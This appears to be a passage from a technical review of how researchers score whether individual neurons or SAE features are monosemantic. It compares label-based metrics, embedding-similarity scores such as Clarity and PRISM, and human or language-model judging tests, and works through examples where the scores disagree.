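If every input has a category, an evaluator can average a neuron's activation over each category and compare the averages. In the table, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average for category *c*, and *p*<sub>c</sub> is that average divided by the sum of all the averages.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>c</sub> |
| Largest share | The highest *p*<sub>c</sub> |
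| Class selectivity index | (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>), where *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is the mean over all other categories |
| Precision | The share of the strongest inputs that belong to one category |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | The chance that a random input from the category activates the neuron more than a random input from outside it, with ties counting half |
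| Mask overlap | Pixels that are both active and labelled, divided by pixels that are either |
| Mutual information | How many bits the activation reveals about the category, Σ *p*(*a*, *c*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *c*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*c*))] |

Entropy is low when few categories activate the neuron, and the other scores are high when the neuron follows the labels closely. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the selectivity index from neuroscience. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses the largest share, computed over known artificial features. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a mask-overlap test, using images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each concept.

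Scores with the same name can have different definitions. The "class selectivity index" in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the labels of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, weighted by activation, rather than averages over whole categories. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the top category with the mean of all categories, including the top one. For a neuron with category averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that version gives 0.47, while the version in the table gives 0.75.

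### Two neurons that the scores rank differently

Suppose there are four equally common categories, and every input in a category produces the same activation. Neuron A's shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and neuron B's are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The last column applies B's pattern to 1,000 equally common categories, two of which activate the neuron equally while the other 998 don't activate it.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | B's pattern among 1,000 categories |
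|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest share | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selectivity index | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC for the top category | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.9995 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A is more polysemantic than B when measured by entropy, because it responds at least a little to every category. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is 2.6 for A and 2 for B. The selectivity index reverses the ranking, because B's top category has less of a lead over the average of the others. The index doesn't depend on how the remaining activation is distributed, so a neuron with shares of 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 would have the same index as B, although its entropy is 1.79 bits and B's is 1 bit.

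Mutual information instead measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the category. B's activation splits the inputs in half, which gives one bit of information about the category. A's activation only separates one category from the other three, which gives 0.81 bits. A neuron can therefore have high mutual information because it responds to several categories.

Which ranking is better depends on whether A's weak responses affect the network's output. If they do, A helps process all four categories; otherwise, A is in effect a detector for one category and entropy is misleading. The averages also don't show whether A responds weakly to every input in a category or strongly to a few.

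The last column shows a more serious problem with the selectivity index. With 1,000 categories, the average activation across the other 999 is close to zero even if one of them activates the neuron as strongly as the top category. A neuron that responds equally to ten categories out of 1,000 still scores 0.98. AUC has the same weakness, but entropy, precision and the largest share still reflect the second category.

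Such disagreements also occur in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training. Neurons in the networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class. Depending on the score, an evaluator could have concluded that batch normalisation made neurons less or more informative. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) later trained networks on the selectivity index, so what the index misses matters for training as well as evaluation.

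### Different measures on the same neurons

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several selectivity measures to the same neurons. They studied AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes, using the 721,536 ImageNet images it classified correctly. They examined 233 neurons in the last convolutional layer and, in the next two layers, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

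The researchers also used two stricter measures than precision among the 60 strongest images and the selectivity index. Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from outside the class does. Maximum informedness is the highest value of recall plus specificity minus 1 across all classes and thresholds. Specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold.

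In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any layer separated a class perfectly. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a neuron that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. This neuron had a precision of 0.97 and a selectivity index of 0.90, but for 92% of the monarch pictures, at least one image from another class activated it more strongly.

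Across neurons, the measures were only weakly correlated:

| | Selectivity index | Recall at 95% precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Selectivity index** | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| **Recall at 95% precision** | | | 0.10 |

The scores can differ widely for a single neuron. The fc7 neuron with the highest selectivity index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among its 100 strongest images. Another fc7 neuron had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest images was orangutans. We would expect this from the arithmetic for 1,000 categories. In fc7, the index averaged 0.85 for a neuron's best class and 0.83 for its second-best.

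Precision covers only a neuron's strongest images. A second butterfly neuron, in fc6, had a precision of 0.98 because 59 of its 60 strongest images were monarchs, but 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also had volunteers look at synthetic images generated to activate each neuron strongly. For one neuron, the volunteers saw dogs and the strongest real image was a retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was computer monitors.

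They then examined neurons that other researchers had classified as bus detectors by mask overlap in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They ran 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 of buses, through each network. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest overlap for buses, 0.11, had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, while a neuron with an overlap of 0.08 had 58. This isn't an entirely fair test of mask overlap, because the original scores came from different images with pixel-level labels, and an ImageNet image with another label may still contain a bus.

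Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their results support that conclusion if a detector has to recognise a whole class, but they don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that responded to one orange-and-black wing pattern would miss monarchs with closed wings and fire for other butterflies, so it would fail the strict tests even though it responds to a single feature. The researchers suggest that the fc6 neuron responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs.

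*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures of how well a proposed description fits a neuron, using both image and language models. It checks whether each measure's score falls when the description becomes too narrow or too broad. Only five measures passed all the checks: correlation between activation and label, cosine similarity, F1, mask overlap and the area under the precision–recall curve.

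The main reason for failure was rarity. When a concept is rare, almost all inputs lack it and don't activate the neuron, and these easy cases swamp scores such as accuracy and AUC. Precision among the strongest inputs failed for a different reason. If a neuron responds to pets, all of its strongest images show pets, but they all show animals too, so "pet" and "animal" both score 1. (The paper calls this measure "recall", because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

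Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct description was known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They scored each measure by how reliably it ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, mask overlap and F1 each scored 0.81, and precision among the strongest inputs scored 0.67. The mask overlap formula can be sound even if researchers set the pass mark too low, so its score here need not contradict the bus results.

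### Category frequency and missing categories

The AlexNet results also show how much a score can depend on how common a category is. The neuron with the highest informedness also responded to monarchs. Its informedness was 0.91, so at most 9% of other images were above the best threshold. That is up to about 65,000 images, compared with 1,241 of monarchs, so up to 98% of the images above the threshold could be something else. (Gale and colleagues report more than 99%, slightly more than their other figures allow.) With four equally common categories and the same hit and error rates, only 21% would be false alarms.

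The way an evaluator averages activations can make an entropy score depend on how often each category occurs. Takahashi and Inaba treat each token in the vocabulary as a category. They add up the neuron's activation on a token and divide by the length of the whole text, rather than by the number of times the token occurs. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two tokens, one of them 100 times as common as the other. The tokens' shares are then 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.08 bits. Averaging over each token's own occurrences would give 1 bit. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores a neuron by the share of its activation energy that comes from one cluster of inputs, and avoids the problem by defining this score for clusters of equal size.

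Missing categories can make a neuron look better or worse than it is. If the labels leave out neuron B's second category, its remaining shares are 1, 0 and 0, so B gets a perfect score on both measures, with an entropy of 0 and a selectivity index of 1. But a neuron whose only concept is missing from the labels will match nothing and look uninterpretable. *Network Dissection* acknowledges this limit. Morcos and colleagues likewise note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features, and a neuron that detects fur would respond to dozens of animal classes.

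The number of categories also affects how likely a high score is by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) ranks all of a model's neurons by their mutual information with each concept. A neuron's "surprisal" for a concept is the negative logarithm of the fraction of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for that concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all *C* concepts. If neurons and concepts were unrelated, the probability of a selectivity of at least *s* would be (1 − *s*)<sup>*C*−1</sup>. A selectivity of at least 0.5 would therefore occur by chance 12.5% of the time with four concepts, but about twice in a million with twenty.

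Knauer and Rodner applied this to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using hospital records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. The highest selectivity was 0.73, so no neuron responded to one diagnosis alone. The best neuron was statistically significant in only two of four prediction tasks. The formula assumes that the scores are independent, but scores for related diagnoses may not be. *ConceptTracer* (2026) instead estimates the chance level by shuffling.

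### Thresholds and dead neurons

Precision and mask overlap require a cut-off above which a neuron counts as active. If any activation above zero counts, neuron A is active on every input, and its overlap with its main category is 0.25. If the cut-off lies between A's weak and strong responses, the overlap is 1. *Network Dissection* sets a separate cut-off for each neuron, so that 0.5% of all image positions count as active. A neuron's overlap with a concept that covers 5% of the positions therefore can't exceed 0.1, even if the neuron is active only inside that concept.

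A second threshold converts the score into a yes-or-no classification. Under the convention that Gale and colleagues examined, a neuron counts as a detector if its overlap with a concept exceeds 0.04. If the neuron's active area and the concept's area are the same size, an overlap of 0.04 means that only 8% of the active area lies inside the concept. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* is much stricter, and counts a neuron as monosemantic only if its largest share exceeds 0.999. It calls its threshold arbitrary but useful for studying trends. Such a strict threshold suits a toy model with exact features, but few neurons in a full-sized network would pass. Reporting the whole distribution of scores avoids having to choose a threshold.

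A dead neuron has no category shares, because every average is zero and the formulas divide zero by zero. Morcos and colleagues give dead neurons a selectivity of 0. *Feature contamination* and *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. A dead neuron then counts as completely unselective. But if an evaluator's code returns 0 for a dead neuron's entropy, the neuron counts as perfectly monosemantic.

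The treatment of dead neurons can decide a comparison between models. Suppose a training-time method leaves 40 of 100 neurons alive, each with a selectivity of 0.9. The average is 0.9 if the evaluator leaves out the dead neurons and 0.36 if they count as zero. An ordinary model with 100 live neurons at 0.6 would therefore score worse under the first rule and better under the second. Neurons that are almost dead can also inflate the average because, as Gale and colleagues point out, a neuron that fires for a single image gets a perfect selectivity index of 1. An evaluator can guard against both problems by requiring a minimum number of firings and reporting how many neurons fall below it.

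## Scoring a neuron by how similar its strongest inputs are

Scores that use labels miss any concept that nobody labelled. To do without labels, an evaluator can collect a neuron's strongest inputs and use a second network to measure how alike they are. This takes three steps:

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, usually between 20 and 100 of them.
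2. Pass each input through an embedding model, a separately trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Inputs with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings, or sort them into clusters and compare the clusters.

If a neuron's strongest inputs are all photographs of parrots, their embeddings should be close together. If half show phones and half show rulers, the embeddings should form two groups. Two common image embedding models are CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

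### Clarity and Polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define two scores of this kind. They first crop each image to the part that contributed to the neuron's activation, so that the background has less effect on the embedding. For *n* images with embeddings *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub>, Clarity is the average similarity over all pairs:

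Clarity = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> cos(*v*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>j</sub>).

For Polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into two groups. The score is one minus the similarity of the groups' centres, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>:

Polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>).

A small case with four images per neuron shows how the scores behave. The angles give the directions of the embeddings.

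| Neuron | Embeddings | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme that varies gradually | −30°, −10°, 10°, 30° | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Two themes | −5°, 5°, 85°, 95° | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One theme and a stray image | 0°, 0°, 0°, 90° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| No theme | Four perpendicular directions | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the top row is coherent. It might respond to dogs that range from pale to dark. But the algorithm has to make two groups, and their centres point to −20° and 20°. The cosine of the 40° angle between them is 0.77, so the neuron scores 0.23. A coherent neuron scores zero only if both groups have the same centre, which rarely happens with real images.

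The other three neurons get the maximum Polysemanticity, although only one of them has two themes. The score does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so a single stray image can determine it. If 29 of 30 images are identical and the other is perpendicular to them, Polysemanticity is 1 while Clarity is 0.93. Reporting both scores helps separate these cases.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores against the judgements of more than 200 people recruited online and found correlations above 0.74. In the test of Polysemanticity, participants looked at a neuron's 20 strongest image patches and chose whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The Polysemanticity score matched their answers better than Clarity did. However, the researchers excluded participants who did badly on control questions built from the neurons with the highest Clarity. This screening may have favoured people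 who already agreed with the embedding model.

### Dropout and sparsity penalties

Dreyer and colleagues then used the scores to compare ways of training four image classifiers. The options included dropout, which switches off a random 40% of neurons at each training step, and a penalty on the size of activations in the last hidden layer. They used DINOv2 to embed the 50 images that activated each neuron most strongly. The table gives Clarity followed by Polysemanticity, in percent.

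| Network | Ordinary training | With dropout | With sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 / 91.9 | 44.0 / 92.3 | 60.2 / 67.0 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 / 89.6 | 47.9 / 89.9 | 56.4 / 87.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 / 83.3 | 47.1 / 83.7 | 52.1 / 83.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 / 84.7 | 39.6 / 78.4 | 48.0 / 71.8 |

The sparsity penalty raised Clarity by about 9 to 15 points in all four networks. It reduced Polysemanticity substantially in two and hardly at all in the other two. Dropout raised Clarity in the VGG networks but made little difference to the ResNets. Small differences in this table mean little, because the Clarity of what appears to be the same ordinary ResNet50 ranges from 44.3% to 47.7% across the paper's experiments.

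Evaluators who report only one of the two scores could also reach opposite conclusions, depending on which they choose. When ResNet34 learned to tell many classes apart, instead of only animals from objects, its Clarity rose from 37.4% to 44.3%, which looks like an improvement. But its Polysemanticity also rose, from 85.3% to 91.9%, which looks like a decline in interpretability.

The comparison leaves out neurons that barely affect the network's output, and the tables of results don't show how many were left out or how accurate the networks are. The higher Clarity could therefore come partly from a change in which neurons are included, or it could have come with worse predictions.

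### The same scores on split neurons

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used Clarity and Polysemanticity to evaluate a method that splits neurons after training. The method groups a neuron's strongest activations by which neurons in the previous layer caused them, then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one for each group. The subunits add up exactly to the neuron's original value, so the network's output doesn't change.

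The researchers applied DUNE and ten other methods to the last layer of DINOv2. They took the 30 images that activated each unit most strongly and embedded them with CLIP. They also computed a C-Score, a weighted average similarity over the 100 images that activated the unit most strongly. The C-Score gives more weight to stronger activations and uses DINOv2's own activations as the embeddings. All figures are percentages.

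| Units | Clarity | Polysemanticity | C-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 59.9 | 23.5 | 36.2 |
| DUNE subunits | 68.0 | 15.1 | 64.9 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 65.5 | 15.0 | 56.9 |
| PCA | 62.8 | 23.5 | 33.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 55.9 | 21.7 | 51.2 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 53.5 | 20.0 | 22.6 |

DUNE has the highest Clarity and is effectively tied with the Matching Pursuit SAE on Polysemanticity. The scores disagree about several other methods. Semi-NMF, which decomposes activations into shared directions, has lower Clarity than the original units, so its units look less coherent, but it has better Polysemanticity and C-Score. When three vision-language models compared grids of each unit's strongest images, they preferred Semi-NMF to every other method, including DUNE.

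A unit's strongest images can also be very similar without one concept accounting for everything the unit does. Bağcı and colleagues chose the best single concept for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.34 for DUNE's subunits, up from 0.10 for the original units, but a single concept still explained only a small part of the subunits' behavior. Some of the shortfall may come from the model that estimated how strongly each concept was present.

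### Weighting every image by its activation

Any fixed number of strongest inputs is somewhat arbitrary, since one neuron may respond to five images in a dataset and another to five thousand. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the choice by using every image and weighting it by its activation. They rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If *ã*<sub>i</sub> is the rescaled activation for image *i* and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of images *i* and *j*, the MonoSemanticity score is

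MS = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *ã*<sub>i</sub>*ã*<sub>j</sub>*s*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *ã*<sub>i</sub>*ã*<sub>j</sub>.

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. It would give tiny scores to any unit that fires on few images, so it could not have produced the reported scores near 1. The researchers presumably used the weighted average that their text describes.

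With DINOv2 as the embedding model, CLIP's original units had an average score of 0.0135, and even the best scored only 0.01 after rounding. An SAE with the same number of units as CLIP's last layer averaged 0.16, and its best unit scored 0.82. With 64 times as many units, the best score rose to 1.00 but the average fell to 0.13. The best score alone is a poor measure of an SAE's quality, since a unit that fired for just two near-identical photographs would also score close to 1.

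The gap between the original units and the SAE is hard to interpret, because the score depends on sparsity as well as coherence. Suppose ten of 1,000 images show parrots and give a unit its highest activation. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. If the other 990 images don't activate the unit, it scores 0.9. If their activations are halfway between the unit's lowest and highest, it scores 0.01, although its ten strongest images are still the parrots.

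The original units in this study are coordinates with no nonlinearity applied, so they can be positive or negative. For such a unit, a value in the middle of the range may mean that nothing relevant is present, yet it counts as a half-strength response in the score. This would explain why the original units' scores are nearly identical. It may also partly explain why SAEs that kept about one unit active per image averaged 0.37, while those that kept 50 active averaged 0.07.

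Pach and colleagues tested the score by showing people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 pairs, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1. At the largest differences, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. Some pairs included original units, so the results are some evidence that those units' strongest images looked less focused. But people saw only 16 images per unit, so the study can't show whether the score handles weaker activations sensibly.

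### Comparing descriptions instead of inputs

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* adapts the procedure to text. For each unit, PRISM works as follows:

1. It ranks text excerpts of 512 tokens by the unit's average activation and takes 1,000 of them, spread evenly through the top 1%.
2. It embeds the excerpts and sorts them into five clusters.
3. A language model reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description of what they share.
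4. PRISM embeds the five descriptions and averages the cosine similarity of every pair.

The result is called a polysemanticity score, but a high value means the unit is monosemantic. Sampling from the top 1% covers more of the unit's behaviour than taking the 20 strongest excerpts would, though it still leaves out the other 99%. Every unit gets five descriptions, which should be nearly the same if the unit has only one meaning. For one SAE feature, for example, all five were about time.

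The researchers compared MLP neurons from two language models with SAE features from two others, using about 60 units from each. To test a description, they had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They computed the AUC, here the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, which is about 0.5 for a useless description.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five |
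|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

They concluded that PRISM interprets neurons more reliably than SAE features. However, they tested only neurons or only SAE features in each model, so the difference could come from the models. PRISM also uses average activations, which may put SAE features at a disadvantage, since a feature that fires strongly on one token has a low average over 512 tokens.

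The polysemanticity scores rank Gemma's SAE features as the most monosemantic units in the study because their descriptions were the most similar. But the features' average AUC was 0.43, which means that texts written to fit the descriptions tended to activate them less than random texts did. Five descriptions can be similar and still be wrong, so high similarity is weak evidence of monosemanticity unless the descriptions also pass a test like this one.

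As a check, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares the similarity of a unit's five descriptions with that of descriptions drawn at random from other units. The random descriptions were usually much less similar to one another. In Llama, however, the real scores were often close to the random ones. The researchers suggest that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse things. Llama's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.52, so poor descriptions could also explain the result.

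Seven people also rated how closely related the descriptions were for eight units, and the researchers report that these ratings agreed strongly with PRISM's scores. For one neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38. Eight units are too few to show how often people and PRISM would disagree. The researchers also acknowledge that using a fixed number of clusters may miss some of a unit's concepts. Using more clusters improved the best description of each unit but made the average description worse.

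### The embedding model decides what counts as similar

All of these scores depend on the embedding model. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, the average score of the original units rose from 0.0135 to 0.48. Each value is probably close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images under that model. The SAE of equal width multiplied the average score in the last layer by about twelve with DINOv2, but raised it by only 23% with CLIP, from 0.48 to 0.59. The SAE scored higher than the original units under both models, but the size of the improvement can't be interpreted without reference to the embedding model.

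The effect on Polysemanticity can be even larger. If a neuron's 30 strongest images have nothing in common, so that every pair has the average similarity, and the images are split evenly into two groups, the neuron scores 0.83 when the average similarity is 0.0135 but only 0.07 when it is 0.48. With CLIP's higher average, a neuron with no theme could therefore appear less polysemantic than the coherent neuron in the four-image example. Real scores would be higher, because real images vary in similarity and the clustering algorithm groups similar ones together. Still, the difference in average similarity helps explain why ordinary networks scored 83% to 92% in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with DINOv2, while the original units in Bağcı and colleagues' experiment with CLIP scored 23%.

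The embedding model can also change which neurons look coherent. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs will score well if the model embeds them close together and badly if it embeds them far apart. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity is low for an abstract concept whose examples seem unrelated at first glance. Conversely, they point out that a network that has to tell a zebra from a striped fish may use their stripes very differently, even though the stripes are similar in meaning.

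An embedding model that groups text excerpts by topic would place the strongest inputs of a comma-detecting neuron far apart. PRISM could correct this if all five of its descriptions mentioned commas, but its instructions tell the language model to look for overarching concepts and not to list or quote the highlighted words. A neuron that detects the word "bank" might get separate descriptions about lending and rivers, and so be scored as polysemantic.

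The main defence of these scores is that they agree with human judgement. Pach and colleagues found that people agreed with the score about equally often whether it used DINOv2 or CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues showed participants three sets of images, two of them from the same neuron, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 85.6% of the time, and the embeddings more than 97%. The researchers suggest that the embeddings may be more reliable than people, though they note that paid participants often rush. Such tests show that an embedding model can recognise what people see in a set of images, but not that the network under study groups the images in the same way.

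Bağcı and colleagues designed the C-Score with this problem in mind. Because it uses the network's own activations as embeddings, it counts only distinctions the network already makes. But it favours methods that build their units from clusters in the same activations. Two simple methods of that kind scored higher than DUNE on the C-Score but did worse than DUNE when vision-language models judged the images and when a single concept had to predict the activations.

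## Asking people or language models to judge a neuron

Much of the case for similarity scores rests on their agreement with people. An evaluator can also put the question to people directly, or to a language model, which is cheaper. The judge usually studies a neuron's strongest inputs and then does one or more of three tasks:

- give a verdict on whether the neuron has one meaning or several
- write a description of what the neuron responds to
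- predict how the neuron will respond to inputs the judge has not seen

Only a prediction has a right answer, which the evaluator can find by running the new inputs through the network and looking at the activations. A verdict can't be checked this way because it depends on how broad a single meaning can be. A description can be checked only through the predictions it leads to. Even perfect predictions don't show that a neuron is monosemantic. For example, anyone who knows that neuron 1929 of ResNet50 responds to both lipstick and wild boars can predict its activity quite well.

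### Forced-choice tests with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people to predict the activity of 767 units from nine image models. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. To make the task as easy as possible, the new images also came from the two extremes of the unit's activations. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

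People were right roughly 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and larger datasets did not help, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The researchers also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activated and how well people could predict it, which is a reason not to use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability.

The 80% accuracy applies only to the extremes of a unit's behaviour. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with new images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic reference images generated to activate the unit, it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not reliably easy to predict in the harder one.

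A polysemantic neuron can also pass the test, because the test measures how predictable a neuron is, not how many meanings it has. If five of the nine reference images show lipstick and four show wild boars, a participant will correctly choose a new picture of a boar over one of a bridge.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet this way would have taken more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid this, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score. It replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. For a new image *q*, the method computes

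*Δ*(*q*) = (average similarity to the strongest references) − (average similarity to the weakest references).

If *q*<sub>+</sub> is the new image that activates the unit more and *q*<sub>−</sub> is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

*p* = *σ*(*k*[*Δ*(*q*<sub>+</sub>) − *Δ*(*q*<sub>−</sub>)]),

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant *k* is the only free parameter, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had judged. The score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images.

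Zimmermann and colleagues found that the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. They then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest of the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The average score was 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones, and the accuracy of 236 new participants was close to these averages.

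The score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units from 835 models. Model averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

A second theme lowers the score, even when a person could still choose correctly every time. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a theme and 0.2 if they don't. For a unit with one theme, *Δ*(*q*<sub>+</sub>) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the strongest references are split evenly between two themes, their average similarity to *q*<sub>+</sub> is 0.5, so *Δ*(*q*<sub>+</sub>) falls to 0.3.

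### Choosing correctly by elimination

People can do better than chance on the forced-choice test without knowing what a unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the reference images that each unit responded to most strongly with images from the middle of its ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, but accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could still see images the unit did not respond to, and rule out the new image that looked more like them.

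In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Relative to the new baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Each baseline is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so this order may be wrong too. Differences of a few points between models on this test are clearly too small to rely on. The Machine Interpretability Score may have the same problem, because it also rewards a choice that depends on similarity to the weakest images.

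Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. In one, participants studied the images that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. A location score of 50 on this task is chance. In the other, participants described the unit in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a text embedding model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

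| Model | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. This is a reason to distrust judgments based on a feeling of having understood a unit.

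The ranking of the models is less certain. The units were SAE features, so the results depend on each SAE as well as on the model. The researchers also chose features that mattered for classifying ImageNet pictures, which would favour a model trained on ImageNet labels.

### Explaining a neuron, then simulating it

For language models, the best-known test comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the judge:

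1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description.
2. Using only the description, GPT-4 estimates the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts. This step is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

A polysemantic neuron tends to score badly because a description of one meaning predicts no activity for the others. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to *n* equally common meanings, and the description covers one of them perfectly. If each meaning accounts for only a small share of the tokens, the correlation between predicted and actual activity is about 1/√*n*, or 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five.

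A low score is still weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a poor description or a poor simulation would also lower it. A polysemantic neuron could also score 1 if the description listed all *n* meanings, or if it listed only one and the others were missing from the texts used for scoring.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how easily such omissions happen. The score uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. The same applies to a second, weaker meaning that the description leaves out. If that meaning occurs in one text in 1,000, it will appear in a sample of five random texts about 0.5% of the time.

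Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6%. To find descriptions that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description and put them in sentences. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of texts for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

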